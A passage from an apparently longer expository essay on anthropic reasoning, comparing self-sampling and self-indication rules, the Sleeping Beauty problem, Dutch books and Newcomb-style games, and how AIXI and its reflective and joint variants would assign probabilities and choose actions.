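### Self-sampling and self-indication

Philosophers have two main rules for an observer who doesn't know which of several observers it is. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you keep each world's prior probability and divide it among the observers in that world who could be you. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) formulates this as assuming that, within each world, you are a random member of your "reference class", the set of observers you count as candidates. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you multiply each world's prior probability by the number of observers in it who could be you. According to *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom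 proposed the name SIA in 2000 while criticising the rule.

Bostrom's incubator case shows the difference. A machine tosses a fair coin. On one result, it creates one man, with a black beard, in a dark room. On the other, it creates two men in separate dark rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. You know all this and find yourself in one of the rooms. Under SSA, the one-room result has a probability of 1/2, and being each man in the two-room result has a probability of 1/4. Under SIA, each of the three possibilities has a probability of 1/3. When the lights come on and you see that your beard is black, the probability of the one-room result rises to 2/3 under SSA and 1/2 under SIA.

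An online analysis covers this case for reflective AIXI, the version whose hypotheses can include agents as powerful as itself. The program for the one-room world needs one bit for the coin. Each of the two programs for the two-room world needs that bit and another for the room. The weights are therefore 50%, 25% and 25%. Seeing a black beard rules out the last program, which raises the one-room world to 67%. All these figures match SSA. According to the analysis, reflective AIXI behaves roughly as SSA prescribes, with a very narrow reference class consisting only of the places in a world that receive exactly its own inputs.

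The conclusion depends on the second bit. An address like "the man in room two" takes more bits when there are two rooms, as in the calculation with k. If each room had a coordinate of fixed length, all three programs would have the same length and the answer would match SIA's. The analysis lists the form of the address among the assumptions it can't prove.

The same analysis covers Bostrom's story of Adam and Eve. A serpent tells them that Eve almost certainly won't conceive, because a child would lead to billions of descendants and it would be an astonishing coincidence for the two of them to be the first people. SSA seems to support the serpent if the reference class includes all those descendants. AIXI would ignore him, because Eve already knows from her experiences who she is, and the number of bits that locate her in the world doesn't depend on how many people come later. AIXI therefore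 can't make a pleasant outcome more likely by resolving to create crowds if things go badly. If sex is worth 1 and the billions of miserable descendants are worth −10, an even chance of conception gives sex an expected value of 1 − 5 = −4.

The case is harder if the descendants have the same experiences as Eve up to the decision, since she might then be one of them. The analysis suggests that reflective AIXI could either press a "create copies" button or refrain, depending on what it expects itself to do. If it expects to press, it may conclude that it is probably already a copy and has nothing to lose, while if it expects not to, it may conclude that it is probably the original and should refrain. A commenter doing doctoral research on the subject found these arguments unreliable because AIXI's prior doesn't account for the complexity of its untaken actions in the way the analysis assumes.

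Another of Bostrom's cases, the Presumptuous Philosopher, is the standard objection to SIA. Two theories of the universe fit all the data equally well, but the second implies a trillion times as many observers. Physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between them. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because the second theory is already a trillion times as likely. SIA seems to imply that the philosopher is right. AIXI reaches the same conclusion only if the extra observers have addresses as short as those of the others, which the argument about density makes doubtful.

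### Three awakenings

The best-known problem on which the two rules give different answers is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of the day, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, what probability should she give to heads? "Halfers" answer one half, which follows from SSA, and "thirders" answer one third, which follows from SIA.

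*Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (Barlow, 2025) restates the philosopher Adam Elga's argument that Beauty should give heads a probability of one third. The researchers could wait until Monday afternoon to toss the coin, so if Beauty learns that it is Monday, heads and tails are equally likely. If she learns that the coin landed tails, she has no reason to favour Monday or Tuesday. The three possible awakenings are then equally likely, and only one of them goes with heads.

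The essay *solomonoff induction and sleeping beauty* argues that the universal prior gives the thirder answer too, with each awakening getting one third. "Heads" is enough to specify one awakening because it implies Monday, and "Tuesday" is enough to specify another because it implies tails. The remaining awakening needs two facts, which take one more bit, but a program can give them in either order, as "Monday and tails" or as "tails and Monday". Together, these two longer descriptions weigh as much as one shorter description. The obvious argument for one half assumes that both tails awakenings need another bit for the day, but "Tuesday" alone already specifies one of them.

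These lengths can't all be right, because descriptions of one, one, two and two bits have a total weight of 1.5, and the Kraft inequality allows at most 1. One way to fix this is to add a bit that indicates whether the coin or the day comes first. But then "Monday and heads" and "tails and Tuesday" are also valid descriptions. Counting every description gives heads 3/8, Monday with tails 1/4, and Tuesday 3/8, so the weight of heads is between one third and one half.

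The author can't prove the general claim but also offers an intuitive case. Someone tosses a coin and, if it lands heads, kills all but a trillion of the universe's trillion trillion trillion observers at random. You have survived, so tails is overwhelmingly likely. The author considers this equivalent to the Presumptuous Philosopher. The conclusion about the coin is right, but the comparison is weak because everyone existed before the toss, which makes surviving ordinary evidence for tails. A halfer who counts the dead as people she might have been reaches the same answer.

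Memory loss raises a separate difficulty, because AIXI by definition has its complete history. A commenter on the analysis of reflective AIXI compared the programs that would print Beauty's remembered experiences. For a Monday awakening, the program can simulate the world and read off her inputs as usual, however the coin landed. For Tuesday, it needs a more complicated rule that skips the erased day. The commenter roughly guessed 49% for each Monday awakening and 2% for Tuesday, which corresponds to between four and five extra bits for the Tuesday program. Another participant answered that a program could search the world for the memories themselves and print whatever comes next. This search finds Tuesday as easily as Monday, so one more bit is enough to specify the day.

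| Assumption about the address | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three awakenings equally long | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| One extra bit for the day after tails | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Coin first or day first | 37.5% | 25% | 37.5% |
| Extra code for the erased day | 49% | 49% | 2% |

All four rows follow from the same prior over programs, so whether AIXI is a halfer or a thirder depends on the programming language.

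### When one copy dies

If each extra copy makes the others harder to locate, removing a copy might seem to make the survivor easier to locate. *Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher* uses this idea to build a game in which a player with the SSA-like probabilities seems to get cheated.

A coin flip determines whether the player is copied. The player assigns a 50% probability to being uncopied and 25% to being each of the two copies, and receives three offers, with chocolate bars as the stakes. In the first, the player gains 2 bars if uncopied and loses 1.9 otherwise. In the second, which applies only if there are two copies, the copy that will be shot gains 1 and the other loses 0.5. Both offers look worth accepting. A gunman then shoots the designated copy. According to the post, the survivor no longer needs a bit to specify which copy it is, so the two branches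 are now equally likely. The player therefore also accepts the third offer, in which the player loses 2 if uncopied and gains 2.1 if copied. Overall, the uncopied player breaks even, the survivor has lost 0.3, and the dead copy had lost 0.9.

The mistake is in the step after the shooting. As a commenter pointed out, surviving only rules out the programs in which the player dies. The other programs keep their lengths, so the weights of 50 and 25 become probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. The third offer is then worth about −0.63, so the player declines it and avoids a certain loss. With coordinates as addresses, the three possibilities start out equal, and the player avoids a certain loss by declining the first offer, which is worth −0.6.

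The post raises the possibility that "the person with my history" becomes a sufficient address once only one such person is left. But a program that picks out whoever lives past a certain moment was just as short before the shooting. If the survivor was always easy to describe, it had more weight than its twin from the start. AIXI discards programs but never shortens them, so an agent can't become easier to find because its copies are gone.

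### Copies that are easy to find

SSA and SIA both treat indistinguishable copies within one world as equally likely to be you. AIXI usually doesn't, since some copies have shorter addresses than others. An online essay on the universal prior calls this position "weird SIA". Extra copies still make a world more likely, as under SIA, but copies with short addresses add much more than copies with long ones.

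In the essay's main example, God creates a million identical people in white rooms with numbers on the outside. The address is the room number in binary, and the program uses three symbols: 0, 1 and an end marker. Each additional digit divides the weight by three. Room 10 is 1010 in binary, which has three more digits than room 1, so you are 27 times as likely to be in room 1 as in room 10. You have almost no chance of being in room 1,000,000.

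This unevenness has some advantages. With infinitely many rooms, SIA becomes certain of the infinite world and then can't divide the probability equally among the people in it. Weights that shrink with the room number avoid both problems. In the essay's code, an infinite row of rooms weighs only about 0.03% more than a row of a million. For the same reason, a theory gains little weight from vast numbers of extra observers, which avoids the Presumptuous Philosopher problem.

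Giving less weight to observers with longer addresses might also help with Boltzmann brains, hypothetical brains with false memories that random fluctuations assemble in empty space. If the universe lasts long enough, they could vastly outnumber ordinary observers with the same experiences. An ordinary observer may still have more weight if the address of a random fluctuation is long enough. *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a theory based on algorithmic probability, namely that you should never bet on being a Boltzmann brain, however many there are. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) gives a more cautious analysis. It shows that algorithmic probability treats copies about equally in some special cases, when their future observations are equally long and unrelated to the past, and emphasizes that the Boltzmann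 brain argument depends heavily on how one assigns probabilities to locations.

The unevenness causes problems in simple cases too. Suppose you wake once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory of the other time, and care only about your present waking. The code gives room 1 a weight of 75%. A bet that pays $30 in room 1 and loses $70 in room 2 then looks worth $5, so you accept it both times and lose $40 overall. The essay's objection is that the people in the rooms are physically alike and equally real, so it is unclear why the length of a binary numeral should have any bearing on who someone is. One can read the weights as degrees of concern instead of probabilities, but caring less about someone because of a room number seems no better.

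A deeper problem is that nobody knows which addresses are short. In the essay's example, a coin toss creates ten people on heads and ninety on tails, in rooms that differ in their numbers, the size of the occupants' hats and the pigeons on those hats. SIA immediately gives heads 10%, and SSA gives 50%. To find AIXI's answer, we would have to know whether the shortest address uses the numbers, the hats, the pigeons or something no one has thought of. An address could even be the instruction "pick a member of this group at random", which would divide a fixed weight among the members, as SSA does.

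A program may also not divide cleanly into a world and an address. The essay suggests a program that reuses the bits describing the world as a coordinate, so that whoever is at that spot would take very few extra bits to locate. The lengths also depend on the choice of universal machine. A ten-bit interpreter can change the weight of an address by a factor of 1,024, as much as the whole crowd in the button example.

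It is sometimes unclear how many copies there are. Suppose a computer two atoms thick runs a simulated person, then splits lengthwise into two computers, each one atom thick. If we count people, one has become two. If addresses point at atoms, the thick computer already had two addresses, one for each layer, and the split adds none. Some supporters of the universal prior see this as an advantage because they never have to say when the second person appeared. Critics reply that a simulated person would then have a reason to pay for thicker wires, even though the thickness doesn't affect what the person experiences.

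### Is it double-counting?

To call this "double-counting" is to assume that each world should be counted once, which supporters of SIA deny. In the coin toss with 1,024 agents, they want the weight of the crowded branch to be multiplied by 1,024. On their view, AIXI gets the answer right with 40-bit coordinates and undercounts when its addresses cancel the effect of the number of copies.

Barlow shows why neither side can win by appealing to common sense alone. He compares an observer inside the experiment, who may have copies, with an ordinary observer outside it, and lists four plausible principles. The insider should:

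- give no probability to what the outsider knows is impossible;
- consider every occupied room equally likely, if told which rooms are occupied;
- agree with the outsider about the coin once they have shared all their information;
- otherwise keep the outsider's probabilities for the coin, given that there are observers at all.

No assignment of probabilities satisfies all four principles unless the number of observers is fixed in advance. Dropping the last principle leaves only one assignment in the cases Barlow considers relevant, and it weights each outcome by the number of observers, as thirders do. For the 2011 coin toss, it gives the crowded branch a probability of 1,024/1,025. If the last principle is kept, a natural halfer assignment gives that branch a probability of one half, but the insider and the outsider can then disagree even after sharing everything they know.

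He also reports a reviewer's impression that most philosophers are thirders, though the published literature doesn't reflect this, and notes that physicists tend to weight universes by their observers. *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans, 2026) adds a dream before Beauty wakes, in which she gives heads a probability of one half. Learning that she has been woken today then lowers that probability, by principles that Lewisian halfers accept.

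*Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal, 2006) proposes a third approach, in which an observer should condition on everything it remembers and ask how likely each world is to contain someone with exactly those memories. In the 2011 example, both branches are certain to contain an agent with AIXI's history, so the coin's probability stays at one half and multiplying by 1,024 would be a mistake. But if the agents see random details that differ from one agent to the next, the branch with more agents is more likely to contain one who sees exactly what AIXI sees, so that branch becomes more probable. Real robots with cameras would see such differences almost immediately.

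AIXI's unequal treatment of copies within one world is harder to defend than its counting a world several times. When the occupied rooms are known, halfers and thirders both accept equal probabilities, and Barlow finds it difficult to see any reason to depart from them. AIXI assigns unequal probabilities whenever one copy has a shorter address than another.

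## Do the counting and the causal reasoning cancel out?

The 2011 comment lists AIXI's counting of copies and its causal reasoning as separate faults. In some problems, though, the two offset each other, so an agent with both chooses better than an agent with only one. A bet in the Sleeping Beauty experiment is a simple example.

Each time Beauty wakes, a bookmaker offers her the same bet. She gains x if the coin landed tails and loses y if it landed heads. If she always accepts, she gains 2x after tails, when she wakes twice, and loses y after heads. On Sunday, before the toss, the expected value of always accepting is x − y/2, so the plan is worth adopting when y is below 2x.

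If she makes no plan and works out the value of the bet when she wakes, the answer depends on her probability for heads, which is 1/2 under SSA and 1/3 under SIA, and on how much she thinks she gains after tails. Under CDT, she counts only the current bet, because accepting it doesn't cause her to accept the bet on the other day. Under EDT, she counts 2x, because accepting now is excellent evidence that she also accepts on the other day, when she is in exactly the same situation.

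| Pairing | Value of accepting | Accepts when | x = 10, y = 15 | x = 10, y = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan made on Sunday | (1/2)2x − (1/2)y | y < 2x | accepts | declines |
| CDT with SIA | (2/3)x − (1/3)y | y < 2x | accepts | declines |
| CDT with SSA | (1/2)x − (1/2)y | y < x | declines | declines |
| EDT with SSA | (1/2)2x − (1/2)y | y < 2x | accepts | declines |
| EDT with SIA | (2/3)2x − (1/3)y | y < 4x | accepts | accepts |

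The Sunday plan counts the extra awakening once. SIA includes it in the probability of tails, and EDT includes it in the payoff. An agent that uses CDT with SSA leaves it out, so at y = 15 it turns down a bet that would earn 2.5 per experiment on average. An agent that uses EDT with SIA includes it twice, so at y = 30 it accepts a bet that loses 5 per experiment on average.

### Bets that lose for certain

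A more severe test is a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock published one in 2004 against halfers who use CDT. On Sunday, a bookmaker offers Beauty a bet that gains her 15 on tails and loses her 15 on heads. At each awakening, he offers one that gains her 10 on heads and loses her 10 on tails. A causal halfer considers both bets fair, so she will accept them for a few extra cents. If the coin lands heads, she loses 15 and gains 10, a net loss of 5. If it lands tails, she gains 15 and loses 10 twice, which is also a net loss of 5.

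The bookmaker must not use information that Beauty lacks. If he offered the second bet only on Mondays, for example, she could infer from the offer that it was Monday. In Hitchcock's version, he sleeps and wakes on the same schedule as Beauty, so he knows no more than she does about the day.

An evidential halfer refuses the second bet, because she expects to lose 20 after tails and gain only 10 after heads. But a different Dutch book works against evidential thirders. *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony* (Briggs 2009), a thesis with a chapter that became the 2010 paper "Putting a Value on Beauty", describes it. The Sunday bet gains 15 on heads and loses 15 on tails, and the bet at each awakening loses 20 on heads and gains 5 on tails. Tails brings two awakenings and so a gain of 10, and an evidential thirder values the second bet at (2/3) × 10 − (1/3) × 20 = 0. Adding a few cents is again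 enough for her to accept, and she too loses 5 whichever way the coin lands.

Briggs also proves that causal thirders and evidential halfers are immune to Dutch books. Both accept a bet exactly when

$$\sum_{W} N_W\,P(W)\,X_W > 0$$

where P(W) is the ordinary probability of world W, N is the number of indistinguishable awakenings in it, and X is what the bet pays at each of them. The proof compares such an agent with an imaginary one who bets only once in each world, at stakes scaled by the expected number of awakenings. An older theorem protects the imaginary agent from a sure loss, and the protection carries over. The proof assumes that the agent makes the same choice at every indistinguishable awakening, that her choice tells her nothing about the coin, and that accepting a bet has no effects apart from its payoff.

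The causal pairing is the more reliable of the two. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer (2015) considers "additive" games, in which each awakening adds separately to the total payout and no action affects later awakenings. He proves that in these games a causal thirder always gets the highest total that a plan made beforehand could achieve, even if she sees different things on different awakenings.

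Evidential halfers are no longer protected against Dutch books when the awakenings differ. In Conitzer's *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2015), Beauty always wakes twice. On Monday, a coin toss determines whether her room is white or black. On Tuesday, a second toss determines whether the room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. Before the experiment, she can pay 20 for a ticket worth 42 if the second toss comes up "grey". Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a ticket worth 33 if the second toss comes up "opposite".

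When she wakes in a white room, halfers and thirders agree that the probability of "opposite" is 2/3. The second ticket is then worth 22 to a causal reasoner, who declines it because it costs 24. An evidential reasoner takes buying it as a sign that she also buys it in the black room. She expects to gain 18 with probability 2/3 and lose 24 with probability 1/3, an average gain of 4, so she buys. With both kinds of ticket, she loses 2 however the coins land. Her mistake is that, because she is in a white room, she leaves out the case in which she would have seen a black room and then a grey one, where buying in the black room loses her money.

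People who favour one half (halfers) still have reasons to prefer EDT in the original experiment. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends them by arguing that CDT doesn't suit the problem, because it lets Beauty suppose that she might choose differently on the other day. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* replies to this kind of defence that EDT measures how welcome the news of a bet would be, whereas a rational agent should consider what her decision causes. Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, rejects the assumption that Beauty should maximise the expected value of her bets. Under the long-run betting strategy he considers optimal, halfers, unlike thirders, remain open to a sure loss.

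### AIXI's side of the table

AIXI gives each program the same weight whichever action it considers, so if we leave action-dependent programs aside, it belongs in one of the two CDT rows. The lengths of the addresses determine which one. Under the four assumptions about addresses in the Sleeping Beauty problem, the probability of heads was 33.3%, 50%, 37.5% or 49%. With x = 10, AIXI accepts the bet for y up to 20, 10, 16.7 or 10.4 respectively. At y = 15, the bet is good, but AIXI accepts it only under the first and third assumptions.

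Only the AIXI that counts the tails world twice follows the Sunday plan exactly. If a causal reasoner gives heads a probability above one third, some version of Hitchcock's Dutch book, with the stakes adjusted, works against it. So in this game a causal reasoner needs the counting that the 2011 comment treats as a fault, and an AIXI that counted each world once would do worse.

This assumes that the Sunday plan, which adds up the winnings from both awakenings, is the right standard. Adding them up is natural if one woman collects all the money, but less so if the experiment creates two people. Armstrong (2017) argues in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* that the correct decision depends on how much the copies care about one another, and that the Dutch book arguments rest on an unstated assumption about this.

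His anthropic decision theory uses the ordinary probability of the coin, the agent's preferences, and the fact that identical copies make identical choices, so it doesn't require a choice between SSA and SIA. In his example, each copy can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. At a price of p, a buyer loses p after heads, and each of the two buyers gains 1 − p after tails.

- If the copies share a goal or want the highest total welfare, the plan is worth (1/2) × 2(1 − p) − (1/2)p, so they buy below 67p.
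- If they want the highest average welfare, the two gains after tails count as one. The plan is worth (1/2)(1 − p) − (1/2)p, and they buy only below 50p.

The most a selfish copy will pay depends on whom she identifies with. Suppose the two possible copies are Beauty and Snow White, and after heads only one of them exists, each with an even chance. If Beauty identifies with her own body, she places no value on a world containing only Snow White. She then loses £p with probability 1/4 and gains £(1 − p) with probability 1/2, so she will pay at most 67 pence. If she identifies with anyone who has her mind, she counts the loss after heads whichever body exists, so she will pay at most 50 pence.

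AIXI is selfish in the sense that its formula adds up only the rewards in its own percepts. But the formula doesn't mention bodies or minds, and the addresses largely play the role that Beauty's idea of herself plays in Armstrong's example. A coordinate of fixed length, like a body, is either occupied or not, and leads to the higher limit. An address such as "the k-th observer matching this description" picks out whoever is there, and leads to the lower limit.

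The same distinction matters in the coin toss with 1,024 agents, where pressing a button gives an agent 1 if it is in the crowd and −100 if it is alone. A plan to press has an expected total reward of (1/2) × 1,024 − (1/2) × 100 = +462, but an expected average reward of (1/2) × 1 − (1/2) × 100 = −49.5. The AIXI that counts the crowded branch 1,024 times presses, as would a planner who wanted the highest total. Someone who says it neglects the branch where it is alone is assuming that the crowd's rewards shouldn't be added together.

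### Erasing AIXI's memory

These results set aside the difficulty that AIXI, by definition, never forgets anything. The online analysis of reflective AIXI recognizes that CDT with SSA-like probabilities can lead to a sure loss, but leaves open whether this agent would suffer one. It includes an offer of $500 for a way to fit memory loss into the theory.

A commenter proposed replacing the agent instead of editing its memory. In this construction, the environment program:

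1. creates a fresh AIXI with the same reward function and no memories, and feeds it the altered history;
2. runs the fresh AIXI in place of the original for the rest of the experiment;
3. gives the original all the reward that the fresh one has collected, and stops.

Two AIXI agents differ only in their histories and reward functions, so replacing one in this way amounts to changing its memory. The new agent can also consider the hypothesis that it is a replacement.

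The commenter then ran Hitchcock's bets, assuming one extra bit for the day after tails, which gives heads a probability of 1/2. Let p be the probability that the agent accepts the waking bet, q the probability that its counterpart on the other day accepts, and ε the small inducement that makes the bets attractive. If the agent has accepted the Sunday bet, its expected total is

$$\tfrac{3}{2}\varepsilon + \varepsilon p - \tfrac{1}{2}(10-\varepsilon)\,q$$

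Accepting always adds ε to the total, and the other agent's acceptance subtracts about 5. So each agent accepts, although both would be better off if both refused. The commenter noted that this has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma and that reflective AIXI agents play Nash equilibria in such games. With the Sunday bet included, the loss is almost exactly 5 whatever the result of the toss.

The commenter had first claimed that reflective AIXI avoids the sure loss, then withdrew the claim but still expected the original agent to foresee the trap and refuse the Sunday bet. That expectation was also corrected. Refusing makes sense only if the agent must take the Sunday bet to receive the later offers, because it then ends up with 0 instead of −5. If the later offers come anyway, the agent foresees that it will gain 10 after heads or lose 20 after tails. It takes the Sunday bet because the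 bet has a slightly positive expected value, and this turns an uncertain result into a certain loss of 5. The waking bets alone already lose 5 on average, so the Sunday bet does not make the expected result worse.

The author accepted that this answered the question and arranged to pay the bounty. But the answer depends on the extra bit that specifies the day. If all three awakenings had equally long addresses, the agent would give heads a probability of one third and value the waking bet at about −3.3, so it would refuse the bet and the trap would fail.

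The construction also depends on its third step, the transfer of reward. The commenter added it because an ordinary AIXI wouldn't care what happened to its replacement, since the two don't share an input channel. In a natural environment, a program need not include such a transfer. An AIXI that expects someone to overwrite its memory tonight has no clear prediction of what it will perceive next. One program predicts that AIXI will receive its successor's rewards, but the commenter saw no obvious reason for AIXI to favour that program unless it had already lost its memory or seen this happen to others.

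### Whose reward counts

A causal reasoner accepts the same bets whether or not it cares about its winnings on the other day. It treats those winnings as fixed, so they add the same amount to the value of accepting and the value of refusing. The prisoner's dilemma is different because each player's action changes the other's reward.

With the usual payoffs, cooperating lowers a player's own reward by 1 point and raises the other player's by 2, whatever the other does. A causal reasoner who valued the sum of the two rewards would therefore gain 1 point by cooperating, and would cooperate even without believing that the players' choices match. AIXI values only its own reward, so for it cooperating is just a 1-point loss, and it defects by the dominance argument.

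Counting copies can't make up for this. If AIXI gives twice as much weight to a world because it contains two players, the values of cooperating and defecting in that world both double, so defecting still has the higher value. In the Sleeping Beauty bets, multiplying an awakening's own gain by the number of awakenings gives the true total. In the prisoner's dilemma, it only multiplies a loss of 1, because the agent's calculation leaves out the benefit of 2.

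A designer could remove the problem without changing AIXI's formula by making each player's reward the sum of both scores. Cooperating would then earn a reward of 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperated, and 3 instead of 2 if it defected. The game with shared rewards is additive, so Conitzer's result applies to it. The original AIXI would cooperate too, once it had learned how the rewards worked.

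Armstrong's theory gets selfish players to cooperate in another way, through what he calls a self-confirming linking. A linking is a restriction on the combinations of choices that two agents can make, and it is self-confirming if it comes true when both believe it. Identical players who believe that they will choose alike both cooperate, which makes the belief true. If they believe that they will choose differently, both defect, so the belief is false. His agents adopt self-confirming linkings with any agent that does the same. AIXI's calculation has no step at which it could adopt one.

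Sharing rewards can also change the answer in Newcomb's problem if the predictor works by simulating the player. If a causal reasoner thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the original, and values the original's money either way, then taking one box has an even chance of adding $1,000,000 and taking both has an even chance of adding $1,000, so the reasoner takes one box. SSA and SIA agree on the probabilities because there is only one world. But if the simulation's reward channel gives no reward for filling the original's box, an agent that values only its own channel loses this reason to take one box.

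Shared rewards are not always enough. In Conitzer's "Three Awakenings", there is no coin toss, and Beauty wakes exactly three times. Each time, she presses left or right, and at the end she receives a single payment:

| Times she pressed right | Payment |
|---|---|
| 0 | $200 |
| 1 | $300 |
| 2 | $0 |
| 3 | $100 |

Suppose she believes she does the same thing on the two other days. If she presses left on both, pressing right today raises the payment from $200 to $300. If she presses right on both, it raises the payment from $0 to $100. A causal reasoner therefore presses right every time and gets $100, although always pressing left would have paid $200. Selfishness can't explain the loss, because all three awakenings share one payment. Counting can't explain it either, because halfers and thirders agree on every probability. The game isn't additive, because the effect of one press depends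 on the others.

Conitzer uses a variant of this game to warn against judging beliefs by what they earn. Beauty plays Three Awakenings with probability 99%, and otherwise receives $100 for each press of the left button. If she knows the odds, she still presses right and makes $99 on average. If she mistakenly swaps the two probabilities, she presses left and makes $201. This false belief earns her more only because it stops her from using the causal argument. The extra weight that AIXI gives to crowded worlds could help in the Sleeping Beauty bets in the same way, so the bets can't settle whether that weight is a correct probability.

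## Does it help if AIXI treats its own actions as evidence?

Beauty does badly in Three Awakenings because she holds her presses on the other two days fixed while she decides what to press today. If she took today's press as evidence about the other days, she would expect $200 from pressing left and $100 from pressing right, so she would press left. AIXI can't reason this way, because its programs receive its actions as inputs and never predict them. Some researchers have therefore studied variants of AIXI that predict their own actions along with their percepts.

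### Two ways to weigh a history

In Hutter's definition, a series of percepts that follows a given series of actions has the weight

$$\xi^{AI}(x_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_{1:t})=x_{1:t}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Each program q reads the actions and prints only percepts. But the universal prior can also serve as a distribution over whole histories. In that reading, a program p has no inputs and prints the agent's actions too:

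$$\xi_U(a_1x_1\ldots a_tx_t)=\sum_{p:\,U(p)=a_1x_1\ldots a_tx_t*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The star stands for anything the program prints afterwards. To evaluate an action, the agent considers only the programs that print the real history followed by that action, and calculates the share of their weight that goes to each possible next percept. Wyeth and Hutter call the agent that plans with these probabilities joint AIXI. They point out that researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that such an agent would fail.

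Suppose joint AIXI is about to play one round of the prisoner's dilemma against a similar machine, and only four programs remain. In one, both machines cooperate, and in another, both defect. Each of these two programs is 10 bits long, because one description covers both machines. In the other two, the machines make different moves, which takes 2 more bits to describe. The four programs' shares of the weight are then 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1.

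When joint AIXI considers cooperating, it ignores the two programs in which it defects. The remaining programs have a total probability of 0.5, and those in which the other machine also cooperates have a probability of 0.4, so the other machine cooperates with probability 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. When joint AIXI considers defecting, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.2. Cooperating is worth 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.4, so joint AIXI cooperates. If the original AIXI used action-independent programs that made the other machine equally likely to cooperate or defect, it would value cooperating at 1 and defecting at 2, so it would defect.

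Wyeth and Hutter prove nothing about the prisoner's dilemma, but the general condition follows directly from the payoffs. Let p_C be the probability that the other player cooperates given that the agent cooperates, and p_D the probability that it cooperates given that the agent defects. Then

$$V(\text{cooperate})=2p_C,\qquad V(\text{defect})=3p_D+(1-p_D)=1+2p_D$$

so the agent cooperates when p_C − p_D is greater than 1/2. Its own cooperation has to raise the probability of the other's by more than half. The two thresholds from earlier sections are special cases. If the mirror program has a share d of the weight and the rest is action-independent, the difference is d. If two players match with probability p whatever they do, the difference is 2p − 1, which exceeds 1/2 when p is above 0.75. In the example with four programs, a mismatch that took only 1 extra bit to describe would give a difference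 of 1/3, and joint AIXI would defect.

Joint AIXI has an advantage in a physical world. A program for the original AIXI needs a second entry point to link the two moves, but a program for joint AIXI has no entry points. If such a program describes two machines with the same circuits in the same situation, they make the same move without extra code. But conditioning can do harm in the Sleeping Beauty bets, because a joint AIXI that gave the three awakenings equal weight would count the second one twice.

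### Evidence from an action or from a policy

EDT is a rule for a single choice, whereas AIXI makes a long series of choices. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, extended both EDT and CDT to agents that alternate between actions and percepts. In their model, the world has a hidden state s, such as the contents of the closed box, which can influence both what the agent does and what it perceives. The value of an action a after a history h is the sum, over possible percepts x, of the probability of x times the reward in x plus the value of carrying on from there. The theories differ only in the probability they use:

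$$\text{action-evidential:}\quad \sum_s P(s\mid h,a)\,P(x\mid s,h,a)$$

$$\text{policy-evidential:}\quad \sum_s P(s\mid h,\pi)\,P(x\mid s,h,\pi)$$

$$\text{causal:}\quad \sum_s P(s\mid h)\,P(x\mid s,h,a)$$

An action-evidential agent updates its beliefs about the hidden state on the action it is considering. A policy-evidential agent updates on its whole policy π for the rest of its life, including what it would do in situations that may never arise. A causal agent updates only on the past. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent that intervenes on its whole policy makes the same predictions as the causal agent, because an intervention provides no evidence about the hidden state.

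They programmed all three theories and ran them on variants of two standard problems:

| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one box | one box | both boxes |
| Newcomb with a contract | doesn't sign, one box | doesn't sign, one box | signs, one box |
| Newcomb with looking | doesn't look, one box | doesn't look, one box | indifferent to looking, both boxes |
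| Toxoplasmosis | doesn't pet | doesn't pet | pets |
| Toxoplasmosis with a doctor | sees doctor, doesn't pet | no doctor, doesn't pet | sees doctor, pets |

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is right 99% of the time and the agent initially believes there is a 50% chance that the box is full. The evidential agents value taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000. The causal agent values taking one box at $500,000 and taking both at $501,000.

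The contract costs $300,000 and imposes a $2,000 penalty for taking both boxes. Signing it before the prediction causes the predictor to expect one-boxing, so a causal agent signs and ends up with $700,000. The evidential agents would take one box anyway, so they don't pay for the contract.

In the version with looking, the agent may look inside the closed box for free before it chooses. An evidential agent that has seen the money takes both boxes, because its choice is no longer evidence about the contents. It foresees this and prefers not to look. An action-evidential agent expects $990,000 if it doesn't look and $501,000 if it does, so it would pay up to $489,000 to avoid looking. When both boxes are transparent, the agent sees the contents before it chooses, so joint AIXI does no better than AIXI.

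The toxoplasmosis problem is a case against EDT. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats, and the agent is handed a kitten. Petting the kitten has a utility of 1, and having the parasite has a utility of −10. Half of all agents have the parasite, and 80% of infected agents pet the kitten, compared with 20% of healthy ones. An evidential agent takes petting as a sign of infection and values it at −7 and refraining at −2, so it leaves the kitten alone. A causal agent values petting at −4 and refraining at −5, so it pets the kitten. Everitt and colleagues side with the causal agent here and with evidential agents in Newcomb's problem, because they judge agents by how much utility they get. They conclude that neither theory is the final answer. Defenders of EDT have replied that an agent who already knows how strongly it is drawn to the kitten learns nothing more about whether it is infected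 by petting it.

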